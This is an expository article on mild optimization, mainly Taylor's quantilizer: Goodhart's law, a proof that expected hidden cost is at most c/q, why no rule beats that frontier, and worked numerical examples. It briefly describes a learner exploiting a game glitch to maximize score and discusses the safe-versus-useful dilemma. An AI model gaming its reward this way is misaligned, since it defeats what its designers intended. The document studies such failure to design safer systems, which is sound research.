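# Formal bounds linking safety guarantees to capability gain in mild optimization

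## The problem: a proxy goal, a hidden cost and a limited optimizer

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the highest achievable score. AI safety researchers study it because the goal they write down for a system is nearly always a proxy for what they want, and a hard search for the best score tends to find the actions on which the proxy is wrong. A system that searches less hard should find fewer of these actions, but it should also achieve less. For a few simple designs, researchers have proved how much protection against hidden harm accompanies a given level of performance. These proofs bear on an old argument in the field about whether a limited AI can be both safe and useful, or is always either too weak to matter or strong enough to be dangerous.

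### Why the top score misleads

Suppose a dozen people bid on an object worth $10 to each of them, and each bids an unbiased estimate of its value, as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. The winner will usually be someone who guessed too high, because the highest bid wins. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it affects anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and takes the top one. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry from Arbital (an online encyclopedia with extensive coverage of AI alignment, since merged into the forum LessWrong), gives a worse case. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the chooser's estimates of them are off by about $2. Five others are worth minus $20 each, and the estimates of those are off by about $100. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate among the five bad actions averages about $96, and the chooser picks a bad action roughly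 nine times in ten, even though every estimate is unbiased. Adding more options makes the problem worse, because a longer list is likely to contain larger errors.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a machine learning version of this problem. A system learns to play video games with the score as its reward. A weak learner can raise its score only by playing better. A stronger one may find a glitch that yields enormous scores. It will then exploit the glitch and neglect the game, so its greater capability makes it worse at what the programmers wanted.

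The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Regressional Goodhart occurs when we select by an imperfect correlate of the goal. For example, a coach who picks a basketball team on height alone will get less skill than expected from the players' heights. Causal Goodhart occurs when we act on something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent deliberately manipulates the measure. Extremal Goodhart, which matters most here, occurs when hard optimization goes beyond the range in which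 the correlation held, to a region where it may fail altogether, often with no sign of trouble at milder settings. The glitch is an example, because a higher score means better play in ordinary games, but the very highest scores come from cheating.

Mild optimization does not help with every imperfect measure. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that if the true value and the measure follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the option with the highest measured score is still the best choice, even if its true value falls well short of that score. Mild optimization would then only reduce performance. It helps only where large errors are concentrated among the top-scoring actions, and the entry does not settle the precise conditions for this.

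A statistician might instead discount the noisier estimates. In the example with ten actions, anyone who knew how unreliable the five bad estimates were would choose well. Demski and Garrabrant accept this in principle, but they worry that the discount is only as good as the prior beliefs behind it. They doubt that any set of beliefs can anticipate the faults of proposals that a search has selected for scoring well under those same beliefs.

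### Proxy utility, hidden cost and the base distribution

An action, written *a*, can be anything from a single move to a whole plan.

The proxy utility U(*a*) is the score that the system assigns to the action. The true value V(*a*) is what the action is worth to the designers. The hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value:

C(*a*) = U(*a*) − V(*a*).

Unless a later passage says otherwise, C is never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates it. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's 2015 announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on the topic, gives the example of a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. U is the profit, and C is the damage from the crash. The cost is hidden in the sense that nobody can calculate it for each action. If the designers could, they would solve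 the problem by subtracting it from the score.

The designers may instead have a way of behaving that they trust on the whole. The base distribution, written γ, is a probability distribution over actions that they believe to be fairly safe, such as the actions a person would take in the system's place, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. Stated exactly, the belief is that the average hidden cost of an action drawn at random from γ is at most some number *c*. This doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple somewhere inside, where a random pick is very likely sound but no one can be sure of a given apple. The bound does limit how probable disasters can be. For example, if the average cost is at most 1, an action that costs 1,000 can have a probability of at most one in a thousand.

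Mild optimization has no agreed formal definition. Taylor and colleagues describe it as designing systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard", but admit that it is unclear how to penalize excessive optimization without a clear way to measure optimization at all. In the usual example, from Arbital's entry *Mild optimization*, a system asked to paint one car pink does so and then stops.

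This behaviour requires the search itself to be mild. A modest goal is not enough, because a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips may still spend every resource it has on making sure that the count is right and that its sensors are working. A penalty on side effects is not enough either. A system that minimizes its impact as hard as it can is still a maximizer, and its search will favour actions that exploit any flaw in the measure of impact. Two rules are meant to define a mild search precisely. A satisficer accepts any action whose proxy utility reaches a set threshold, and a quantilizer picks at random from the top-ranked fraction of the base distribution. Any theorem in this area applies to particular rules like these, which are always somewhat narrower than the intuitive notion of mildness.

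### What its inventors hoped for

Taylor's 2015 quantilizer was the first MIRI proposal to come with a proof about its safety. MIRI described it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function steers the system towards good outcomes that a person might not have thought of, while γ steers it towards predictable strategies. Suppose a system's task is to lower the rate of cancer. It could do this by raising the rate of some other fatal disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A badly written utility function could give this plan a high score, but a quantilizer is unlikely to choose the plan if it has a low probability under γ.

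The 2016 agenda made mild optimization one of eight research areas. It distinguished research that tries to get the objective right from research that tries to make systems behave tolerably when the objective is wrong, and placed mild optimization in the second group. Taylor and colleagues noted that many AI systems of the time were already mild optimizers because they weren't capable of optimizing harder, and that this protection would wear off as the systems improved. Game designers had faced a small version of this problem, and limited how far ahead their chess programs searched so that people could enjoy playing them.

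Nobody involved thought the problem was solved. The agenda described the hard part of quantilizing as finding a γ that is safe to sample from and whose top one per cent also solves the task. *Mild optimization* expresses the hope for a fallback that might make a design rely less on its other parts, which engineers should still try to make safe on their own. Demski and Garrabrant liked that one can trust a class of actions without trusting any member of it. But they disliked the adjustable fraction, because an operator can keep changing it to get what seems to be better performance while the risk rises, until something fails, perhaps suddenly.

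### Too weak or too dangerous

The safety-capability dilemma is whether a system that optimizes weakly enough to be safe will still do anything worth doing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answers no in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He calls the difficulty the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and gives a sponge as an example of something that does nothing dangerous. He argues that within a couple of years after one group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, several others will be able to as well, and the first group's safe system does not restrain them. The safe system must therefore have a "pivotal use", a task large enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His stand-in for such a task, which he does not recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He concludes that "there are no pivotal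 weak uses", because any system that could do this would be far too powerful for weakness to keep it safe.

Other Arbital entries put the point less absolutely. *Relevant powerful agent* says that many safety proposals restrict an AI so severely that it can no longer do anything about the larger danger, while proposals for AIs with enough impact to matter run into all the usual safety problems. *Relevant limited AI* describes an AI in a sealed box that may only produce mathematical proofs. A simple checker reads each proof, reports a single bit indicating whether it is valid, and discards it. People could probably trust that bit, but no one has a plan for saving the world with reliable knowledge of which theorems are provable. *Safe but useless* compares an overly restricted AI to scissors blunted until they cut only clay. Still, these entries present the search for an AI that is both limited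 and useful as an open problem. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that the problem is impossible in principle, and he thinks people would solve it given a century and unlimited retries.

A commenter on *Relevant limited AI* objected that the entry set the bar for usefulness too low. The commenter argued that if a safe AI costs ten times as much to run as an unsafe one that does the same work, people will deploy the unsafe one unless something prevents them, so a safe design has to come close to matching the best unsafe design. The reply granted that how useful a safe AI must be depends on how fast one expects AI to develop. In this dispute, "useful" therefore doesn't mean scoring well on a proxy, and the level of usefulness required depends on what competitors can do.

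The worry is still current. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists the need for dangerous capabilities in pivotal processes among the core difficulties on what it calls the orthodox view. *Bounded AI might be viable* challenges this view with the conjecture that there is a "Goldilocks Zone", in which systems strong in some abilities and weak in others safely deliver the main benefits of superintelligence. If capability comes in several kinds, a system need not be strong in the ones that make it dangerous.

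### Three claims that share a name

The dilemma is easy to state loosely, and three different claims pass under its name:

1. In one family of designs, safety falls as capability rises.
2. In every possible design, safety falls as capability rises.
3. No design is both capable enough to be useful and safe enough to run.

A mathematician can hope to prove the claim for one family of rules by taking a rule with an adjustable setting, such as the quantilizer's fraction, and working out how cost and performance change with that setting.

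The claim about every design is false if taken literally, because designers who find and correct an error in the proxy make their system safer and may also make it more useful. A more careful claim is that no choice of rule avoids the trade-off when the proxy and the base distribution are held fixed. That could be true, and one could try to prove it.

Neither claim about falling safety implies that no design can be both useful and acceptably safe. A car takes longer to stop at higher speed, but it can still be safe enough at a useful speed. To rule out such a design, one must specify the minimum useful capability and the maximum acceptable expected harm, then show that no design meets both conditions. Those thresholds come from facts about the world, such as what rival developers can build, and a formula relating cost to performance does not include them. Yudkowsky makes this kind of argument,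 based on his judgement about which tasks would be large enough to matter and how much power they take, and he offers no theorem for it.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and predictions

Even the modest claim about one family is ambiguous, because "safety falls" could mean that a system does more harm or that its designers can rule out less harm. Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer guarantees that a box of 100 fuses contains at most three duds, and a customer takes ten.

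At most three of the ten are duds. This upper bound holds for every box that satisfies the guarantee and every way of taking the ten. It is also possible for a box to satisfy the guarantee and for three of the ten to be duds, which gives a worst-case lower bound. The customer therefore cannot prove "at most two" from the guarantee alone. Predicting the number of duds in the handful requires knowing something about where the duds are, which the guarantee doesn't specify. If the box has three duds and the customer picks at random, the handful contains 0.3 duds on average, a tenth of the bound. The average is higher if duds tend to lie at the top of the box, where the customer reaches first.

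For AI systems, the belief that γ has a low average hidden cost corresponds to the manufacturer's guarantee. An upper bound is a figure that the system's expected hidden cost will not exceed, whichever permitted cost is the real one. A lower bound identifies a permitted cost under which the system does badly. More ambitious lower bounds cover a whole class of rules by showing that, for each rule in the class, there is some permitted cost under which it does badly. Neither kind of bound determines which permitted cost is the real one.

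So when an upper bound rises with capability, the designers lose some assurance, but the system has not necessarily become more harmful. If there is a matching lower bound, better mathematics cannot restore that assurance, and the designers will need further assumptions about the proxy or about γ. Yudkowsky's form of the dilemma is a prediction about what powerful systems would do, and no upper bound, however large, can establish it.

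Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the case for quantilizing assumes "the least convenient possible cost function" among those that give the average action a low cost. There is no particular reason to expect the real cost function to be that bad, but a search for high scores does favour errors, as the auction showed. Demski and Garrabrant add that a large enough space of options is bound to contain some that amount to adversarial strategies, even if no adversary put them there. How close the real hidden cost comes to the worst permitted one depends on why the proxy is wrong, which varies by application.

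## The quantilizer's cost bound and why no rule improves on it

The upper bound on a quantilizer's expected hidden cost has a matching lower bound, and the proofs use only sums and inequalities. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Quantilization*, dates Taylor's "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint", whose title states most of the theorem, to September 2015. Taylor's longer paper appears in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a list of papers from a 2016 workshop. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems with proofs and extends them slightly. Carey's "implicit reward" is the negative of the hidden cost, and human demonstrations serve as the base distribution.

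### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer takes as input the base distribution γ, the proxy utility U and a fraction q, where 0 < q ≤ 1. When there are finitely many possible actions, it works as follows.

1. Rank the actions from the highest proxy utility to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the probabilities of the actions under γ, and stop at the action that brings the total to q or past it.
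3. Give each action above the stopping point the probability γ(*a*)/q.
4. Give the action at the stopping point whatever probability is left, so that the total comes to 1.
5. Give every lower action a probability of zero, and draw one action at random from the resulting distribution.

Suppose a person would choose plan A 6% of the time, plan B 10% of the time and other plans the remaining 84%. Plan A scores 10 on the proxy, plan B scores 8, and everything else scores less. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses plan A with probability 0.06/0.1, or 60%. Plan B lies across the boundary of the top tenth, so it gets the remaining 40%. Plan A is ten times as likely as under γ, and plan B four times.

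The "top tenth" is a tenth of the probability under γ, not a tenth of the list of actions. A million bizarre plans that a person would almost never think of take up almost none of it, however well they score. Plans with zero probability under γ take up none, so a quantilizer never chooses them.

Ties at the boundary need a convention. Suppose plan B is two plans, each with a probability of 5% under γ and a score of 8. Carey ranks tied actions in an arbitrary order, so one of the two gets the whole 40% and the other gets nothing. One could also split the 40% evenly. Expected proxy utility is the same either way, and neither plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under γ. The convention has no effect on the bound, but it can affect how much harm the system does, because the two plans may have different hidden costs.

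An equivalent procedure is to draw actions from γ one after another, discard any that fall outside the top fraction q, and carry out the first that falls inside. (In the example, plan B is kept 40% of the times it is drawn, because only 4 of its 10 percentage points fit into the top tenth.) This takes 1/q draws on average, so ten for q = 0.1 and a thousand for q = 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore behaves as γ does on the best tenth of occasions, as ranked by the proxy. When q = 1, it keeps every draw and so imitates γ. As q shrinks, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that γ could produce, and it always takes that action once q is no larger than the action's probability under γ.

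LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Anyone who can sample from γ and score the samples can follow the procedure. But Carey points out that a real system learns from a limited set of demonstrations, without access to the distribution behind them, so it only approximates the quantilizer. The theorems cover only the exact rule, and an approximation may do worse.

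### The cost bound

Write Q(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. An action above the stopping point has Q(*a*) equal to γ(*a*)/q. The action at the stopping point gets that much or less, because it only has to fill the gap that the higher actions left, and its own probability under γ is large enough to cover the gap. All other actions get zero. So for every action,

Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/q.

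In other words, the density ratio is never more than 1/q. Multiply both sides by the hidden cost C(*a*), which is never negative, and add up over all the actions:

Σ Q(*a*)C(*a*) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(*a*)C(*a*) ≤ c/q.

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. The middle is 1/q times the expected hidden cost of γ, which the designers believe is at most c. The quantilizer's expected true value is therefore at least its expected proxy utility minus c/q. In MIRI's summary of the result, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of γ, and one that samples from the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times that of γ.

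The bound follows from the drawing procedure. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps one draw in ten, so the kept draws contribute a tenth of their average hidden cost to the average for γ. The discarded draws cannot offset that contribution, because no action has a hidden cost below zero. If the average for γ is 1, the kept draws can therefore have an average hidden cost of at most 10. The argument fails if the proxy sometimes underrates actions, since underrated actions among the discarded draws could then offset overrated ones among the kept draws. It also covers only a single decision, and repeated decisions can weaken the protection.

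The derivation does not use the proxy utility, so the bound holds however badly the designers wrote the proxy. It would also hold for a rule that sampled from the *bottom* tenth of γ. Capping the density ratio provides the safety, and the ranking only determines what the system achieves within the cap. The bound also does not require anyone to know which actions carry the hidden cost. The multiplier 1/q requires no estimates, but turning it into an actual limit on harm requires a value for c.

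The same inequality limits the probability of any particular disaster. If the hidden cost is 1 for actions that cause the disaster and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of the disaster. If γ leads to the disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 leads to it at most one time in ten thousand. With q at one in a million, the limit is 100%, which gives no protection. An operator who wants protection from a rare disaster has to keep q well above the probability of that disaster under γ.

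### Why a better rule can't avoid the cap

The quantilizer's cost bound is the best possible for the performance it delivers, given only the average hidden cost of γ. This holds even though the quantilizer treats all of its top-ranked actions alike and uses only a ranking and a set of probabilities.

Let P be any rule for choosing actions, random or not, and suppose its designers want the same guarantee. They want its expected hidden cost to be at most 1/q times that of γ, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. Pick any action *b* that γ might take, and suppose that *b* is the only action with a hidden cost, of size c/γ(*b*). The average hidden cost under γ is γ(*b*) × c/γ(*b*) = c, so this is one of the costs that the designers have to allow for. Under P, the expected hidden cost is

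P(*b*) × c/γ(*b*) = c × P(*b*)/γ(*b*).

The last factor is the density ratio at *b*. If it exceeds 1/q, the guarantee fails. Because *b* could be any action, P's density ratio must be at most 1/q everywhere.

A rule that gives any probability to an action γ never takes has no guarantee, which Carey states as a separate part of the theorem. The action's hidden cost adds nothing to the average under γ, however large it is, so the designers' belief about γ does not limit it.

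Together with the upper bound, the argument shows that if a rule takes only actions that have positive probability under γ, its worst-case expected hidden cost is exactly c times its largest density ratio. For a quantilizer, this is c/q if the top-ranked action has probability at most q under γ. If that action's probability is greater than q, the quantilizer always takes it, and the largest density ratio is less than 1/q.

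(Anyone who checks Carey's proof should know that it contains a slip. Where it verifies that the concentrated cost is permitted, it takes the average over the rule being tested, when the average should be over the demonstrations. The calculation is correct once one makes that change.)

Among all distributions that give each action *a* a probability of at most γ(*a*)/q, the quantilizer's has the highest average proxy utility. It gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next, until the probabilities sum to 1. The last action included may receive less than its cap, and all lower-scoring actions receive zero probability.

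The proof that no other way of pouring does better is short. Let M be the proxy utility of the action at the stopping point, and let P be any other rule that respects the cap. For every action,

(Q(*a*) − P(*a*)) × (U(*a*) − M) ≥ 0.

If the action scores above M, the quantilizer gives it the maximum allowed probability, so Q(*a*) is at least P(*a*) and neither factor is negative. If it scores below M, the quantilizer gives it zero probability, so neither factor is positive and the product is at least zero. If it scores exactly M, the product is zero, so the treatment of ties doesn't matter. When the products are summed over all actions, the terms with M cancel because the probabilities under Q and under P both sum to 1. The sum is therefore the quantilizer's expected proxy utility minus that of P, and it is at least zero because every product is.

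### The frontier between performance and guaranteed cost

These results imply that for any rule, some quantilizer has a guaranteed cost no higher than the rule's and an expected proxy utility at least as high. The guaranteed cost is the lowest upper bound provable from the average cost of γ. For a rule whose largest density ratio is *r*, the guaranteed cost is c × *r*, and the quantilizer in question is the one with q = 1/*r*.

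Every possible rule can be plotted as a point on a graph with guaranteed cost on the horizontal axis and expected proxy utility on the vertical axis. The quantilizers form a curve that starts at q = 1 and runs to the right as q shrinks, and no point lies above it. The curve has no gaps because a rule's largest density ratio can be any number from 1 upwards, and each of these numbers corresponds to a value of q.

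The largest ratio cannot be less than 1, because a rule that made every action less likely than γ does would have probabilities summing to less than 1. It equals 1 only if the rule copies γ. Imitating γ is therefore the safest behaviour on this measure, and always doing nothing has a worse guarantee unless γ also does nothing every time. This is because the designers have assumed that γ is acceptable as a whole, but have assumed nothing about any single action, and doing nothing can also have a high hidden cost. Designers who know that switching the system off is harmless can use that extra knowledge about the hidden cost to prove more.

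The theorem thus proves one version of the claim that safety falls as capability rises. With the proxy and γ fixed, and with nothing known about hidden cost beyond its average under γ, no rule gets more proxy utility than the quantilizer without a higher bound on expected cost. The quantilizer can gain proxy utility only by lowering q, which raises its cost bound, c/q. When lowering q cannot raise proxy utility, as when every action has the same score, there is no trade-off and the designers should imitate γ.

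The theorem also implies that some quantilizer has the highest guaranteed true value, defined as expected proxy utility minus worst-case hidden cost. It does not specify the best q, which depends on c and on how quickly proxy utility rises towards the top of the ranking. The best q may be 1, which is plain imitation.

### An example with four kinds of plan

Suppose a system chooses among plans. Under γ, 90% of the plans have a proxy utility of 1, 9% have 3, 0.9% have 5, and 0.1% have 100. Each plan with a proxy utility of 100 also has a hidden cost of 1,000, and the other plans have no hidden cost.

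The average proxy utility under γ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.009 × 5 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.315, and the average hidden cost is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 drops the plans that score 1 and makes every other plan ten times as likely. It has a 90% chance of picking a plan that scores 3, a 9% chance of picking one that scores 5, and a 1% chance of picking one that scores 100. Its expected proxy utility is 4.15, and its expected hidden cost is 10, which equals the bound. The expected hidden cost also equals the bound at the smaller values of q, because the quantilizer still makes the costly plans 1/q times as likely.

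Now suppose the scores stay the same, but the plans that score 100 are harmless and each plan that scores 1 has a hidden cost of about 1.11. The average under γ is still 1, but the quantilizer with q = 0.1 never takes a plan that scores 1, so it incurs no hidden cost. In an intermediate case, every plan has a hidden cost of 1, and the quantilizer incurs a cost of 1 at every value of q.

| q | Expected proxy utility | Hidden cost if it falls on plans scoring 100 (equal to the bound) | Hidden cost if it is the same for every plan | Hidden cost if it falls on plans scoring 1 |
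|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.315 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.15 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 14.5 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Within each row, the system behaves identically in all three cases because it uses only U, γ and q. But with q = 0.1, its expected true value is −5.85 if the harmful plans are those scoring 100, and 4.15 if they are those scoring 1. Imitating γ yields 0.315 in both cases. An operator who knows only that the average hidden cost under γ is 1 cannot tell whether quantilizing would be much worse or much better than imitating γ.

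Imitation (q = 1) gives the best guarantee here, a true value of at least 0.315, whereas the quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees −5.85. If γ were more trustworthy, with an average hidden cost of at most 0.2, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give the better guarantee, 2.15 compared with 1.115 for imitation. Lowering q further to 0.01 would reduce the guarantee to −5.5.

The example also shows how other sensible-looking rules fall short of the frontier. One such rule usually imitates γ but occasionally chooses a plan that scores 100 instead. To match the quantilizer's expected proxy utility of 4.15, it has to make that choice about 2.9% of the time. Plans that score 100 are then nearly 30 times as likely as they are under γ, so the guaranteed cost is close to 30, compared with 10 for the quantilizer. If the rule must keep its guaranteed cost to 10, its expected proxy utility is only 2.20.

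A rule could also skip the very top of the ranking, since an absurdly high score is suspicious. Suppose it ignores the plans that score 100 and samples from the next 10% of γ. Its guaranteed cost is again 10, but its expected proxy utility falls from 4.15 to 3.16, so it is strictly worse than the quantilizer by the theorem's standard. However, if the plans that score 100 are the harmful ones, then unlike the quantilizer, the trimmed rule avoids all of the hidden cost.

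Both judgements are correct, because they rest on different information. The theorem allows the hidden cost to fall anywhere. If it falls on the plans that score 3, for instance, the trimmed rule and the quantilizer both incur a cost of 10, so trimming gains nothing. Designers who have good reason to distrust the highest scores, as the winner's curse suggests they often do, know more than the theorem assumes. They may be right to trim, but the optimality theorem then no longer applies to their problem.

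### Why choosing a single action loses the guarantee

There is a simpler way to combine optimization with imitation, which is to give each action a bonus for being likely under γ and then take the action with the highest total. The total might be

U(*a*) + λ log γ(*a*),

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the bonus. This resembles mild optimization, since a bizarre action needs a very high score to overcome its low probability.

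A rule that always takes the same action *b* has a density ratio of 1/γ(*b*) at *b*, so its guaranteed cost is c/γ(*b*). If a person would take *b* 30% of the time, the guaranteed cost is only about 3.3c. But this figure depends on how finely the actions are described. Suppose that plans to buy shares also specify the second at which to place the order, so that each plan splits into 1,000 versions that are equally likely under γ. Every version loses the same amount of bonus, λ log 1,000, so the ranking of the plans doesn't change, and the rule picks one version of the plan it picked before. That version has a probability of 0.03% under γ, so the guaranteed cost rises to more than 3,300c, although the system is doing practically the same thing.

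The split does not harm a quantilizer in this way. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer spreads its choice over the many versions of its top-ranked plans. No version becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected cost is still at most 10c.

The single-action rule loses its guarantee when actions form a continuum, as when a plan includes an exact time or the exact angle of a robot's joint. Any single action then typically has probability zero under γ. A hidden cost of a billion on the chosen action, and no cost elsewhere, would average zero under γ, so even a perfect record for γ would not rule it out. Basing the bonus on γ's probability density does not help, because the rule still picks a single point. Carey draws this conclusion for every algorithm that picks one action to maximize a weighted sum of optimization and imitation.

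As far as Carey knew in 2019, all published methods for combining reinforcement learning with imitation were variations on a weighted sum. One began with pure imitation, and another ignored any demonstration that did worse than the system expected to do on its own. They were not designed to cope with errors in the reward, and Carey warns that using them for that purpose could lead to arbitrarily severe losses.

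The problem comes from always choosing a single action, not from weighing the score against likelihood. A rule that always took the action at the 90th percentile of γ would have the same problem. A rule that weighs proxy utility against how far its whole policy departs from γ can still choose actions at random, and its guarantee then depends on how well it limits the density ratio.

Real harms are arguably not so finely targeted. A share purchase that is harmless at one second past noon is unlikely to ruin anyone at two seconds past. If all actions in some neighbourhood of the chosen one have the same hidden cost, and γ gives that neighbourhood probability *p*, then the cost of the chosen action is at most c/*p*. For the share purchase, this bound is again 3.3c.

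The objection is sound where its premise holds, but the premise concerns the hidden cost, which the designers cannot calculate. The premise is plausible for the timing of an order or the angle of a joint, but much less so for a system that writes code or transfers money, where changing one character can turn a harmless action into a ruinous one.

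## How much performance a given cost bound allows

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. This cap on the density ratio also applies to the actions the designers hope for, so a quantilizer can't make success more than 1/q times as likely either. The theorem therefore limits how hard a task can be before the safety guarantee becomes useless.

### Success and catastrophe

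Suppose an action drawn from γ accomplishes the task with probability p and causes a catastrophe with probability c. (This is the same c as before, if a catastrophe has a hidden cost of 1 and everything else has none.) Adding up the inequality Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/q over the successful actions gives

probability of success ≤ p/q,

and adding it up over the catastrophic ones gives a bound of c/q on the probability of catastrophe. Designers who want a success chance of s therefore need q to be at most p/s. The catastrophe bound is lowest when q is as large as that condition permits, and it then equals

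s × c/p.

Suppose a person would accomplish a task one time in a thousand, with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. To be sure of success, the designers need q = 0.001, and the best catastrophe bound they can get is one in a million. If they accept a 10% chance of success, they can use q = 0.01, and the bound improves to one in ten million. But if the person would succeed only one time in a billion, certain success requires q to be one in a billion, and the catastrophe bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

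The important quantity is p/c, the probability of success under γ divided by the probability of catastrophe. For example, designers who need a 90% chance of success and will accept a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe need a γ that succeeds at least 9,000 times as often as it causes a catastrophe. A very hard task can meet this condition if catastrophes are rare enough.

In the worst case, every catastrophic action also counts as a success. With a ratio of a million, one successful plan in a million is catastrophic, and a quantilizer that always picks a successful plan cannot avoid that one. If all the catastrophic actions are failures, the same quantilizer never causes a catastrophe. The success probability p/q is also only an upper bound, which the quantilizer reaches if the proxy ranks every successful action above every failure. If each successful plan has a failing counterpart that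 is equally likely and scores equally well, the system may never succeed more than half the time, however small q is.

No other rule has a better guarantee for the same chance of success, because a rule that succeeds with probability s must make at least one successful action s/p times as likely as γ does.

Plain imitation can match this figure if the system can retry until it succeeds, ordinary failures are harmless, the system can tell when it has failed, and each attempt is an independent draw from γ. In the first example, it needs a thousand attempts on average, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, so the total risk is about one in a million. A quantilizer instead evaluates candidate plans with a proxy and carries out only the one it selects. This helps when failures are harmful or only one attempt is possible, but the proxy must be able to recognize a successful plan in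 advance.

### How fast performance grows

When success is a matter of degree, the gain from a smaller q depends on how the proxy scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed under γ, the quantilizer's expected score exceeds γ's average by φ(z)/q standard deviations. Here z is the cutoff for the top fraction q, in standard deviations above the average, and φ(z) is the standard normal density at z.

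Some quantities, such as personal wealth, take extreme values much more often than they would under a normal distribution. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a score above *u* is 1/*u*^α for every *u* of at least 1. A smaller α makes extreme scores more likely, and the average is finite only if α is greater than 1. When it is, the quantilizer's expected score is (1/q)^(1/α) times γ's average.

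| q | Factor by which the cost bound grows | Gain in standard deviations, normal scores | Multiple of γ's average, Pareto with α = 2 | Multiple of γ's average, Pareto with α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.75 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.67 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.37 | 32 | 534 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 4.95 | 1,000 | 285,000 |

If scores are normally distributed, most of the gain comes from the first increases in the cost bound. Sampling from the top tenth raises the expected score by 1.75 standard deviations and multiplies the bound by 10. Going from the top thousandth to the top millionth multiplies the bound by another 1,000 but adds only 1.58 standard deviations. When the top fraction q is very small, the gain grows extremely slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln(1/q).

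Performance grows faster with Pareto scores. When α is 2, it grows as the square root of the cost factor, and when α is close to 1, it grows almost as fast as the cost factor. It can't grow faster than the cost factor if the proxy utility is never negative. The utility then satisfies the same inequality as the hidden cost, so a quantilizer's expected score is at most 1/q times γ's average.

Whether quantilizing is worthwhile depends on how large the benefit and the cost are to begin with, as well as how fast each grows. If the cost starts out tiny and the benefit large, designers may gladly accept 100 times the cost for triple the benefit.

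### The best choice of q

The guaranteed true value is the expected proxy utility minus c/q. Suppose proxy scores under γ are normally distributed with mean zero, and the average hidden cost under γ is at most c = 0.01 standard deviations. Imitating γ then guarantees −0.01, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 1.65, and one with q = 0.01 guarantees 1.67. The guarantee is highest near q = 0.025, where the expected score is 2.34 and the cost bound is 0.40, which leaves about 1.94. By about q = 0.003 the guarantee is no better than that of imitation, and at q = 0.001 it is −6.6.

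The maximum exists because c acts like a fixed charge. Let T be the amount that the top fraction q contributes to γ's average score, which is q times the average score within that fraction. The guaranteed value is then

(T − c)/q.

In the worst case, all of c falls within the top fraction, however small that fraction is. Widening the fraction brings in lower scores but spreads c over more actions. The guaranteed value is an average, so adding an action raises it only if the action scores above it. The designers should therefore widen the fraction until the next action's score equals the guaranteed value, which happens at 1.94 in the example.

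By the same rule, imitation, which drops no actions, is best when even the lowest-scoring actions score more than γ's average minus c. This is why, in the earlier example with four kinds of plan, imitation gave the best guarantee when the average hidden cost was 1 but not when it was 0.2. If scores are normally distributed, some actions are always bad enough to drop, so imitation is never quite the best choice.

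A more trustworthy γ permits a smaller q, but when scores are normally distributed, this raises the guaranteed value only modestly. If c falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the best q falls to about 0.0004, and the guaranteed value rises from 1.94 to 3.36.

Heavy tails change the answer considerably. With Pareto scores, α = 2 and c = 0.01, the guaranteed value is highest at q = 0.0001. The expected score is then 200 and the cost bound is 100, which leaves a guaranteed value of 100, compared with 1.99 for imitation. Up to half of the quantilizer's expected score could be error. At q = 0.000025, the expected score is 400, and all of it could be error.

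Reducing q all the way to zero almost never improves the guarantee. If γ's average score is finite and no single action takes up the whole top fraction, that fraction's contribution T shrinks towards zero as q does. The amount subtracted from it, c, stays the same, so c eventually exceeds T, and dividing the negative difference by an ever smaller q makes the guarantee arbitrarily bad. To avoid this, the expected score would have to grow at least as fast as 1/q, which is impossible when the average is finite.

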